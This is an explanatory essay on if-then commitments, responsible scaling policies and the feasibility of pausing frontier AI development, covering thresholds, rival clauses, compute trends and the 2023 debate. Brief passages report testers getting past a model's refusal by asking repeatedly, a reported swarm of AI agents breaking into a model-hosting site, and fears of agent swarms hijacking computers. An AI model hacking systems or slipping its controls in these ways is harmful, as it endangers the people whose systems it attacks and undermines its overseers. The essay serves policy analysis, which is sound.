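# If-then commitments as a way to lock in AI safety fallbacks early

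## What if-then commitments and fallbacks are

An if-then commitment is a promise to respond in a stated way if a stated condition occurs. In AI safety, the condition is usually that a new model has a dangerous ability, and the response is to have certain protections working before going further, or else to stop. AI companies have published such promises since 2023. Some legislators now require companies to write them, and governments have begun to discuss shared versions.

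The standard example concerns biological weapons. Suppose a company publishes a promise about its future language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. If a model can walk a novice through making and releasing a catastrophic weapon, the company will offer it only in a form that reliably keeps even determined users from getting that help. It will also store the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy and run) where terrorists are very unlikely to reach them. Later, the company trains a stronger model, and its testers find that it gives novices real help. Under its promise, the company can release the model only with filters, monitoring and security in place. Until these are ready, it holds the model back and builds nothing stronger.

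Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop the idea the year before, worked through this case in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington. He defines an if-then commitment as "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place," and adds that the developer will delay release or development if it needs time to get the mitigations ready. The addition is important because the commitment is hard to keep mainly when safeguards are late, and without it the company would have promised nothing about what to do then.

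### The parts of a commitment

The trigger is the condition that activates the response (Karnofsky calls it a "tripwire"). When a developer defines it as a level of model ability, it is called a capability threshold. Karnofsky defines the novice fairly exactly, as someone with a college education, no deep expertise in the field, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. The model meets the condition if it gives such a person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10 percent. Karnofsky did not specify how much damage counts as catastrophic. Developers usually set the trigger somewhat below the dangerous level to leave a margin for error.

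Testers then use evaluations, which measure what a model can do or how it behaves, to find out whether a model meets the condition. Ideally, they would recruit people who fit the description, give them basic equipment and the model, tell them to make the weapon, and compare them with a group that has no model. Nobody can run this test, so the Carnegie Endowment primer lists substitutes. Testers can set laboratory tasks with a harmless pathogen that poses similar difficulties. They can have a human expert play the part of a future AI over a chat channel, which shows where novices get stuck and produces transcripts for quicker tests. Or they can ask the model exam questions in biology and chemistry, which is the cheapest method and was the most common in 2024.

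Examination questions are much easier than coaching a weapon-maker, so a model that fails them probably cannot do the real task, but a model that passes may or may not be able to. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit, recounts that several developers released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices. The developers acted on this doubt without needing proof that the models were dangerous.

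The response is the promised action, and it often varies with the circumstances. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), the first published policy of this kind, if a test crosses its warning level and Anthropic already has the matching security measures, it activates them and continues training. If it lacks them, it pauses training and checks whether the test was too cautious. If it was, Anthropic introduces new tests, revises the policy and resumes training. If the model is in fact close to the dangerous level, training stays paused until Anthropic has defined the next safety level and put its security measures in place. If the model has already passed the dangerous level, Anthropic immediately locks down the weights, and senior staff decide whether to delete them.

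The last part of an if-then commitment is who decides whether a model has met the trigger, whether the safeguards suffice, and whether the commitment itself may change. In 2023 Anthropic kept all of these judgements in house. A designated officer oversaw the policy and reported to the board each quarter. The board approved amendments after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in choosing directors.

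*Taking control* (2023), a paper on policies against human extinction from AI, objects that if-then commitments let the company choose how to manage the risk and how much of it to accept, with no penalty for breaking its word. It also objects that development continues until auditors have clear evidence that a model already has the dangerous ability. Safety margins and the 2025 precautions partly address the objection about evidence, but not the objection about who decides, which the framework's own proponents largely concede. Karnofsky wrote that voluntary commitments alone were unlikely to keep risks low, and that developers should face stricter rules than they would set themselves. He defended the voluntary promises as prototypes for regulation.

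### Main plan and fallback

A developer that adopts an if-then commitment normally intends to keep building more capable models and to improve the safeguards as it goes. This is its main plan, the approach to safety that it currently relies on. Anthropic said in 2023 that it aimed to make powerful models safe to use and did not intend to prohibit them. The fallback is what the developer will do if the main plan proves inadequate, most obviously because the safeguards are too weak for the models' capabilities. It might be much stronger safeguards, a release to a few vetted users, or a pause, which is a halt to training, internal use or release of models above a stated level until stated conditions hold.

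For people who think frontier AI is already too dangerous to build, a pause is the main plan, and they want it now. For a developer that means to keep building, it is a fallback, and it comes with terms for starting again. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes the pause in this way, as a stop to further gains in capability that lasts until protective measures have caught up. (METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, was then called ARC Evals.)

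How long that takes depends on what is missing. In the weapons example, the gap may be in computer security, which a company can improve with money and engineers. If a model could cause human extinction, or could automate AI research and so speed the arrival of one that might, METR thought the gap could be in the basic science of AI safety, and that a policy might then commit the company to pause indefinitely. A pause could therefore last a few weeks or have no end date, and an indefinite pause might put a company out of business even if it could easily absorb a short one.

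A developer can have a fallback plan without promising to use it. In an if-then commitment, the developer ties the plan to a condition and tells other people about it. The commitment can also require some preparation, since a pause that would bankrupt the company is hardly a fallback. In 2023 Anthropic committed to managing its finances so that it could afford to pause training, and to keep serving its partners during the pause with existing models that had already passed their safety tests.

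### Four forms of the promise

If-then commitments differ in who makes them and in what would release the maker from them. The four relevant forms are a promise by one developer, a promise conditional on what rivals do, a legal requirement, and an agreement between states.

A promise by one developer is the quickest kind to make because it needs nobody else's consent. Anthropic's 2023 policy, a nearly pure example, committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale up outran its ability to follow its own safety procedures. The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards imminent catastrophe, and Anthropic would invoke it only after consulting governments. But the developer can also change such a promise without anyone else's consent. METR's *Published company policies*, an index of such documents,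 lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4. Anthropic withdrew the pause pledge in February 2026.

A promise conditional on rivals contains a rival clause, a term that lets the maker relax or drop the promise because of what competitors do. The wording of the clause makes a great difference. METR suggested in 2023 that a developer might carry on past its own limits if it judged the risk from other companies' models unacceptable and had exhausted every other way of reducing it, including hard lobbying for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Karnofsky's shorter sample asks for far less. His developer may stop complying once some company outside the scheme is close to building more capable models. Under METR's wording the developer has to make a humiliating public admission,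 whereas under Karnofsky's short version it needs only a fast competitor, which in this industry is the normal state of affairs. (His paper also points readers to METR's fuller language.)

A law can require companies to keep if-then commitments without dictating what those commitments say. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, describes three options: companies can make voluntary commitments, governments can force companies to write commitments and stick to them while leaving the substance to the companies, or governments can write the triggers and responses themselves. California's Senate Bill 53 takes the second option. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024, updated December 2025) quotes the law as requiring large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that covers, among other things, how they define their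 thresholds. A large developer therefore still chooses its own triggers, but it is legally required to follow the framework that contains them.

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, wanted governments to set requirements that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain milestones and relax if progress slows. They saw companies' if-then commitments as a stopgap until such regulation was complete.

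An agreement between states would bind governments to act on a shared trigger, and so reach developers that no single country can regulate. It is the least developed of the four. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 27 nations agreed to work on common thresholds for severe risk, including AI help with building biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. This starts to define a trigger, but the nations did not settle on what they would do if it were met.

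### From the first policies to the 2026 frameworks

The first if-then commitments were companies' own promises. Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September 2023, and METR, which had advised on it, published a general account of such policies a week later. It said each policy should cover five things: the limits beyond which scaling is unsafe, the protections needed, the evaluations, the response if protections fall short, and accountability to outsiders. OpenAI followed in December with a "beta" Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024.

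These early texts already differed in the "then" part of their commitments. OpenAI would release a model only if safeguards had brought its risk down to "medium" or below, and would develop a model further only if its risk was "high" or below. Google DeepMind named its dangerous capability levels but, as Karnofsky pointed out, did not specify which safeguards applied at each level, leaving that to later judgement.

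The Seoul summit turned a practice of three companies into something like an industry norm. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy of the companies' pledge, lists sixteen signatories, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, with thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable and a process for responding if they were reached. If no safeguards could keep the risk below the threshold, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The pledge was voluntary, and signatories could later change their approach if they publicly explained why.

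Four more companies joined, bringing the total to twenty. Near the end of 2025, well after the deadline, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counted eight that had not published the promised framework, including all three Chinese signatories. METR compared the twelve published frameworks. Nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development, though all twenty companies had promised at Seoul not to develop a model whose risks they could not contain.

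Such documents are now called frontier safety frameworks. Each is a developer's published policy on severe risks from its most capable models, usually built on capability thresholds. The comparison in the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* shows that the promised responses vary widely, so knowing that a company has a framework tells a reader very little about what it has promised. OpenAI promises to halt further development at its "Critical" level until its safeguards meet a specified standard, and Meta also promises to stop development. Amazon promises not to release a model publicly without appropriate safeguards. NVIDIA's top tier requires a detailed risk assessment and approval from an independent committee, and the company's own AI ethics committee would qualify.

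There is also little evidence yet on whether the frameworks work. Bengio and colleagues note in the 2026 report that outsiders have done little to assess compliance, partly because most of the documents are recent and no standard external audit exists. They also cite a study that found AI companies had kept some of their earlier voluntary commitments far better than others.

The case for making these promises early therefore depends on two conditions. Agreeing on a fallback now must keep it usable while the main plan is still running, and the developer or state that made the promise must honor it when the trigger is met, even while rivals press ahead. Either condition can fail alone. A company may have a pause fully prepared but refuse to use it, or be willing to pause but no longer able to.

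## How a fallback is lost while the main plan is still running

If a government decides two years from now to halt AI development, it will need to know where the chips are and have rivals who are willing to stop too. The dangerous models must also not have been copied onto thousands of hard drives already. These conditions depend little on how well the main plan is going, so the pause that developers hold in reserve can become impossible even while they release better models with better safeguards every few months.

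### The latest start date

A fallback that needs preparation has a latest start date, which is the expected date of danger minus the lead time (the time needed to get the fallback ready). Suppose an agreement among the major powers to pause would take 18 months to negotiate and set up. If the danger is 24 months away, the governments can wait up to 6 months before starting. If it is 15 months away, they needed to start 3 months ago, and they have lost the fallback. At that point, the models still behave well, tests find no problems, and the main plan looks as good as it did a year earlier.

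Nobody has a reliable date for the danger, which makes waiting riskier than it looks. Suppose a government thinks the danger is equally likely to arrive in 12, 24 or 36 months. If it starts today, it will be ready in time in two of the three cases. If it waits seven months, it will be ready in only one. It will also have learned nothing about which date is right, because none of the three will have passed.

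In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) examines the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and finds no clear point of no return in any of them. He argues that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or knows before training what a model will be able to do. He concludes that governments should act early. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has helped to plan what a halt to AI development would require. One could give the same advice about almost any uncertain danger, but the processes he describes are distinct, and there are figures for several of them.

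### More developers able to continue

A pause holds back a capability only if everyone who could build it stops. The number who could build it grows as followers catch up with the leaders and as the computing power needed to build it falls.

Many of the followers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January, on an index that combines many benchmarks. Its running list of findings, *Open-weight models*, gives a gap of about three months for October 2025. Hacking ability seems to spread more slowly. In October 2026 Epoch put the gap in that area at six to seven months.

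The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) got a similar result in its own tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which AISI published in July 2026, reports that leading open-weight models were four to five months behind the frontier on 70 short hacking tasks. On a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, the best open model was just under seven months behind. For most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months.

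Researchers disagree about whether the gap between open and closed models is narrowing. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, measures how many months open models took to match each score first reached by a closed model on 17 benchmarks. The gap was four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten on private ones, and it had widened on both since January 2025. The post raises the suspicion that developers of open models train towards the public tests. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but well behind the strongest closed American models.

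The estimates range from three to ten months. If followers keep up their pace, a developer that pauses alone for a year should expect someone else to publish an equivalent model before it resumes.

Publication also removes the other kind of fallback, stronger safeguards. A company that serves a closed model can monitor its users, ban some of them, add filters or withdraw the model, but it loses these options for good once the weights are out. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model, occasionally refused a hacking task, AISI's testers got past the refusal by asking a few more times. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Z.ai warned that its next model, GLM-5.3, was very good at exploiting security flaws, so the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened its controls. By the end of October Epoch AI had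 used GLM-5.3 to develop working attacks on six Firefox releases from security fixes that users had not yet received, for roughly $1,000 each.

Falling compute needs have a slower but broader effect. Better algorithms and training data let a developer match last year's model with less computing power. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the compute needed falls tenfold each year, with an 80 percent chance that the factor is between 2 and 50. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found a fall of 2 to 6 times a year, while MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a higher estimate.

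These differences matter a lot to anyone who hopes to enforce a pause by monitoring large clusters of chips. Barnett writes that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips used to train AI. The table shows how many GPUs a model would need in two years to match the ability of one that needs 50,000 today, assuming the same chips and training time.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Whose estimate | Chips needed after two years |
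|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Epoch AI, low end | 12,500 |
| 6 times | *International AI Safety Report 2026*, high end | about 1,400 |
| 10 times | Epoch AI, best guess | 500 |
| 50 times | Epoch AI, high end | 20 |
| 60 times | MIRI | about 14 |

Inspectors could probably find 12,500 chips. Fourteen would fit in a cupboard.

The evidence for all these rates is thin. Few developers disclose how much compute they use, so researchers fit trends to a handful of models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates a median of about 10 times a year, using a method it describes as "quite unreliable".

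How long a fallback lasts also depends on where the gains come from, which is disputed. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more as training runs get bigger. One was the move from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer. In the paper's small experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at one scale and 26 times as efficient at a scale thirty times larger. If this holds for frontier models, someone with a small hidden cluster gets much less of the benefit, and a cap on large training runs would slow the progress that makes the cap less effective. Epoch AI points out, however, that the result depends on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude.

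The Epoch article gives more weight to better data, including data that stronger models generate. It mentions DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019 that learned from a larger model and kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities with about 3 percent of the training compute. Small developers can use this technique too, but they need a strong model for theirs to learn from. So if the leaders paused, the followers might also slow down, and the present lag may understate how much time a pause would gain.

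Training a model is easier to control than running it. Barnett notes that a model which needed tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a few. Its weights fit in about a terabyte, and no one has found a way to prove to a rival that every copy is gone. Running models is also getting cheaper: *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would therefore have to watch small clusters as well as large ones. If a commitment's trigger is a finished model with the dangerous ability, it takes effect after the chance to control that model's training has passed. This is one reason to set the trigger lower, with a safety buffer.

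### Stopping costs more each year

Anthropic was a much smaller company in 2023, when it promised to keep its finances able to withstand a pause in training. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million for all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. At the later rate, Anthropic spends its 2023 total roughly every four days. Some of that money pays for running existing models for customers, which could continue through a pause, so the figure overstates what a pause would waste.

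Revenue has grown along with the spending. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion in August. They also judged that the open models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks behind that growth. If a company stopped improving its models for long, its customers could therefore switch to open models, probably at a lower price. AISI found that one long hacking run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2.

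A pause also becomes harder to justify as a company takes on more investors. Anthropic raised money in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, and on 1 June it confidentially submitted a draft filing for a stock-market listing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI had valued itself at $852 billion in March and was widely reported to be planning a listing too, as Michigan Public's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public* (2026) noted. People who buy at these prices are paying for years of growth. Managers who announced an open-ended pause would have to justify it to shareholders who never agreed to one, whereas in 2023 they had a few private backers to persuade.

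Barnett expects the wider economy, armed forces and private users to come to depend on AI in a similar way, and he thinks this would be difficult to reverse. He proposes designing the pause so that people keep the models they already have and only the development of stronger ones stops. That would spare users much of the disruption but do little to reduce investors' losses. Companies can still afford short pauses (OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026), but a pause of a year or more now puts far more money at risk than it did when companies first promised one.

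### AI-assisted research shortens the time left

The latest start date can also move. Suppose the agreement needs 18 months and the danger is 24 months off at the current pace of research. Three months later, 21 months of research remain. If AI systems then double the speed of research, those 21 months shrink to ten and a half. Diplomats and chip inspectors work no faster than before, so the governments, which had three months of slack, are now seven and a half months late.

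In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues that something like this has begun. He wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly able to build their successors. He also cited a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. If he is right, any response with an 18-month lead time is already too late for this danger.

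How far the acceleration will go is uncertain. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up software research, which in turn improves AI, without needing more chips. Safeguards and rules that were adequate at first could then become inadequate very quickly. Whether the loop speeds up or peters out depends on how much progress each increase in research effort produces. Economists of AI express this as a number, with 1 as the dividing line, and the estimates that Epoch AI reviews fall on both sides of it. A shortage of chips could also slow the loop if the biggest efficiency gains appear only in very large training runs. Amodei can see the research inside a leading company, but outsiders have no good way to check his account of its speed.

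Automated research would also make the fallback harder to enforce. Barnett thinks that to keep a long pause effective, governments would have to restrict some research into more efficient training, and that they could do this by tracking and regularly interviewing the fairly small number of people able to advance the field. That method fails once software can do those people's work.

### The tools for a coordinated pause do not exist

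A company can pause by itself with an email to its staff. A pause across companies and countries needs equipment. The version Barnett considers would gather AI chips into monitored data centres, follow new chips from the factory, and check that nobody was using them for forbidden training. Early work on monitoring exists, but he says it must get beyond prototypes and become robust enough to withstand attacks by states. Without trusted monitors, governments would be left with cruder methods. In the last resort each would switch off its chips and let the other's inspectors confirm it, and so give up the income from existing models as well. The lack of tools thus makes a pause both slower to arrange and more expensive. (How states might check on one another is a large subject in its own right.)

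Employees of frontier AI companies said much the same in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement published that July which eventually gathered 1,386 signatures. They wrote that their companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, that there was a real risk of capabilities outrunning anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that competition kept any one company or country from slowing down alone. They said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools.

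The signatories were unusually senior. They included Amodei; Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI; Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind; and Ilya Sutskever, the head of Safe Superintelligence. These people would have to carry out a slowdown, so their view that they cannot yet coordinate one deserves weight. But they did not promise to do anything. The statement has no trigger and no response, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that it does not call for a pause.

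The signatories' personal comments show little agreement beyond the request itself. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" and wanted the world to coordinate to slow it down. His colleague Joshua Achiam did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become sprawling or excessive, The Decoder reported. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government became involved. Sutskever thought the effort would work only if it was international, and warned that a bad version could make things worse. The more than one thousand signatures therefore show broad support inside the companies for having the option to slow down,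 but much less support for using it.

### Evidence of danger can make a fallback easier

Public and political opinion can make a pause easier over time, unlike the processes described so far. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that for years most policymakers were hard to persuade that AI needed more than a hands-off approach, because the models then looked like ordinary consumer technology. Safety advocates had to settle for transparency laws, export controls on chips and other measures that kept options open. He thought that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with alarming hacking abilities, had changed this. In his view, the evidence of risk was now plain, the public was objecting to unregulated AI, and policymakers had become unusually open to acting.

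Amodei's own proposals show the shift. He now wanted mandatory testing by outsiders and a government power to block dangerous models, which he had considered premature in 2023 and 2024. But as the head of an AI company, he is not a neutral judge of what politicians will accept, and politicians who are open to legislation may not pass it. He also worried that the early steps were at least a year behind the technology.

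Time can also make a pause more useful. In his September essay, Amodei argued that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how advanced AI goes wrong. Researchers can learn far more from current models, and he thought an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. On this view, a government willing to pause only once would have wasted its chance by pausing in 2023.

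All this concerns political feasibility, which is whether governments and companies are willing to stop. Technical feasibility is whether stopping would work if they were. The same event can increase one and reduce the other. A model that is very good at hacking frightens ministers into action, but six months later an open-weight equivalent may be on computers they can't reach. Barnett's ratings of how easily each loss could be reversed divide along similar lines. He rates the lobbying power of AI companies, states' refusal to accept inspections and weak enforcement as reversible, but considers advances in algorithms and the creation of a dangerous model almost impossible to undo.

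So waiting for better evidence is reasonable only if the evidence arrives before the latest start date. If the fallback has a lead time of 18 months, an incident that changes politicians' minds 20 months before the danger leaves enough time to prepare it. If the same incident happens 15 months before the danger, politicians will be willing to act, but the fallback can no longer be ready in time.

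### What a signature leaves undone

An early promise can settle what the parties will do, but it does not build a monitoring device or bind a company that has not signed. It may also do little to restrain a company that has signed. Z.ai signed the Seoul pledge as Zhipu.ai and missed the deadline for its safety framework. In 2026 it released GLM-5.3, which Epoch AI ranked in October as the open-weight model with the strongest hacking ability. The pledge did not clearly forbid the release, since each signatory chose its own thresholds.

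Barnett advises governments to locate existing chips, keep chip production in a few places, pay for better monitoring, require companies to report dangerous capabilities and start talking to rivals. He expects these steps to cost relatively little now, and none of them requires anyone to halt AI development.

In the earlier example, suppose negotiation takes 8 of the 18 months and building the equipment takes 10. Governments that sign an agreement today but build nothing yet cut their lead time to 10 months, so they could still act on a danger 15 months away. But they have to start building within 5 months, and building the equipment will take longer than 10 months if chips spread to more places in the meantime.

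## Why agreement may be easier before the trigger, and what it costs

Signing early saves negotiating time only if the parties are willing to sign. The people who designed if-then commitments thought companies and governments would be more willing before a model reached the trigger than after. In 2023 this was one of their main arguments for seeking conditional promises rather than an immediate halt. Simple arithmetic supports them, but it also shows why a signature may count for little once the parties have to act on it.

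### A sceptic's signature

Suppose a company would gain 10 from signing an if-then commitment, because regulators, customers and prospective staff would think better of it. If one of its models reached the trigger, the company would lose 100 from the promised pause. Its managers doubt that AI will become dangerous soon and put the chance of reaching the trigger at 5 percent. Their expected loss is 5 percent of 100, or 5, which is less than the 10 they gain, so they sign. If they were first asked after a model had reached the trigger, signing would make the pause certain. They would lose 100 to gain 10, so they would refuse.

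Delay may also make agreement easier, as Evan Hubinger argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had helped draft the company's responsible scaling policy (RSP), the usual name at the time for a company's if-then commitments. He pointed out that the strictest terms apply only to future, more powerful models, and that companies and governments give up possible future gains far more readily than gains they already have. If the managers discount the future at 20 percent a year, a pause that would cost them 100 today counts as 58 when it is three years away, and the expected cost drops from 5 to about 3.

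Ignoring the discount, the managers would sign at any probability below 10 percent. Managers who put the chance at 30 percent would expect to lose 30 and would not sign, unless they valued the promise for its own sake. So among companies that care only about money, the signers are those that least expect to have to pause.

The weakness appears when a model reaches the trigger. The company has already collected its 10, and it can now either pause and lose 100 or withdraw from the commitment. It does better by withdrawing unless it would lose more than 100 by doing so. If it would lose only 20, through bad press and resignations, it withdraws. Managers who foresee this when they sign expect to lose only 1 (5 percent of 20), and even those who see a 30 percent chance of reaching the trigger expect to lose only 6. An easy exit therefore attracts more signatures but makes each one worth less.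 Competition makes withdrawing more tempting, because a company that pauses loses ground to those that carry on.

The parties therefore have reason to agree on the penalty early too. If withdrawal cost 150, the company would keep its promise and pay 100 for the pause. With a 5 percent chance of reaching the trigger, its managers would still expect to lose only 5, so they would still sign. Once a model had reached the trigger, they would fight the penalty as hard as the pause.

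### One text for people who disagree

The sceptic in this example signs because of a disagreement about the risk. Holden Karnofsky's *We're Not Ready* (2023) based its main case for conditional promises on such disagreement. It described three groups who would not join a campaign for an immediate pause. The first thought the dangers were far-fetched or far off. The second thought they were real but expected safeguards to be ready in time, partly because researchers would have better models to work on. The third thought the risks were real but small, and cared more about keeping the United States ahead of other countries.

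He argued that all three groups could support a conditional pause, and that broad support would make it easier to pass well-designed laws. The first group expects no model to reach the trigger, and the second expects the safeguards to be ready when one does. The third group is harder to win over, because a pause could make the country lose the lead they want to protect. A rival clause is the natural concession to them. Hubinger made a similar point about people who doubted that language models would ever become dangerous, saying that the policies' restrictions would never take effect if those people were right.

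Constitutional economics, the study of how people choose the rules they will live under, offers another reason to agree early. People accept a rule more easily when they do not yet know whom it will hurt, which economists call the veil of uncertainty. Suppose four developers think they are equally likely to reach the trigger first. Whoever does will have to pause and lose 100, and each of the four gains 30 from knowing that the leader will stop. Each expects to lose 25 on average and gain 30, so all four sign. If they wait until one has pulled ahead, that developer expects to lose the full 100 and refuses to sign, while the other three want the agreement more because they no longer expect to be the one that pauses.

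Agreement may be easier when developers don't know whom a commitment will restrict first, but in 2023 AI developers could already make a good guess. A few companies were clearly ahead, and a start-up could be fairly sure one of them would reach a dangerous capability before it did. The argument works better for dangers that could come from an unexpected direction, such as a small developer finding a much more efficient training method.

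An early text can also give everyone the same point at which to act. Without one, each worried employee or official has a private idea of when AI has gone too far, and each new model is only a little better than the last. Hubinger thought calls for a "pause" were vague in this way. He wrote that anyone who wanted a pause presumably had a condition in mind for ending it, and should press companies to put that condition in their policies. He also thought governments were good at dealing with an industry in which 80 percent of companies had accepted a standard and the rest were going ahead without it, because the remedy was obvious. Karnofsky cared less about the exact trigger. He thought the most valuable step was to agree that the world needed to prepare for a pause, and that people could revise the conditions later. In practice, each developer chose its own thresholds, so a finding that requires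 one company to stop may not require another to do anything.

### A reason to prepare

A company that has promised to pause unless its safeguards are ready has a motive to get them ready. Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post about the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, lists this first among his original goals. He had hoped the promises would act as "forcing functions" that made developers work urgently on safeguards. For that purpose the commitments did not have to be ironclad, as long as companies would find it embarrassing to fall short. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who had helped refine the idea, thought that even preliminary policies such as Anthropic's created urgency about protective measures and made a pause more likely if the measures came too slowly.

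This benefit is limited when a company thinks the trigger is unlikely to be met. Suppose a company would lose 100 by pausing and thinks there is a 5 percent chance that it will have to. It should spend at most 5 on safeguards that would make the pause unnecessary. If its managers plan to withdraw from the commitment instead, at a cost of 20, it should spend at most 1. The company will spend more as the trigger comes to look likelier, but by then it may have too little time. The low estimate that made it willing to sign therefore also gives it less reason to prepare early. The prospect of embarrassment helps only if the embarrassment would cost the company more than the safeguards.

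A costly response also gives a company a motive to avoid finding that its model has reached the trigger. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis by an AI governance research institute, reports that Anthropic gave this as one reason for changing its policy. Reaching a higher threshold would have required very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare the threshold reached, which could have misled outsiders about the risk. In the example, a company that runs its own tests can save 100 by calling the results inconclusive. People should therefore be less willing to trust a company to judge whether it has reached the trigger when the promised response is harsher.

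### The debate of 2023

Supporters of the first policies were arguing with people who wanted AI development to stop at once, but several of these supporters agreed that stopping would be better. Karnofsky wrote, "If it were all up to me, the world would pause now". He put the chance of transformative AI within a few years at more than 10 percent, and thought adequate protection could not be ready in time if it came that soon. His ideal pause would have been global, backed by regulation, and would have covered general improvements in AI, major algorithmic advances and building more of the most useful chips. He thought it plausible that the pause should last for decades. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. Some readers asked how far these ties had led him to favour company policies over a halt.

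His stated reason was that a campaign for a full pause might produce a bad partial one. Some countries might ban AI development while researchers moved to others. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during a ban on large training runs, so that progress leapt ahead when the ban ended. Weak rules might restrain only the careful companies. But he thought a moratorium passed by the US Congress would probably be good, even without international enforcement, if it had broad public support and lasted until the science was convincing. He thought a pause by executive order, which the next president could cancel, would be bad. He held both opinions with little confidence.

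Hubinger was more ambitious for the policies and wanted them to become the pause. In his plan, companies would first promise to stop at certain levels of capability, and governments would then turn the promises into law. While models were weak, the plan would rely mainly on tests of what they could do, which he thought careful testers could make reliable. Meanwhile, researchers would learn to check whether a model was safe by understanding its internal workings, and the law would eventually require that check for any model that might be able to take over. A company that could not pass would have to stop scaling and move its resources into understanding its models.

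In 2023 nobody knew how to make the last check. Hubinger wanted companies to say so in their policies and leave an explicit gap for it. The gap made signing easier, since no company could yet work out how burdensome the strictest requirement would be, but it also meant a company could later fill it with something undemanding. Hubinger thought people who wanted a permanent stop could use the same framework with thresholds that were essentially impossible to meet.

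Christiano estimated that a very good policy, properly carried out, might cut the risk tenfold. He expected clear signs of dangerous capabilities before a catastrophe, and thought realistic requirements would then lead developers either to manage the risk or to pause. One reader called the figure wild because so much depends on how hard the underlying safety problem is. Christiano thought a lasting, global and enforced pause that included hardware would reduce the risk further, but he did not want it to be the only option. Like Karnofsky, he said voluntary promises could not replace regulation. METR presented its policies as only a first step that worried companies could take on their own.

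Critics thought this first step would replace the others. Some campaigners for an immediate halt accused safety researchers of misleading politicians by publicly promoting something milder when the researchers believed development should already have stopped. Others feared that policymakers would think too highly of vague promises. Another objection was that pausing "until" safeguards are ready presumes that they will be. A company deciding when to resume would also face the competitive pressure that had driven it to scale up.

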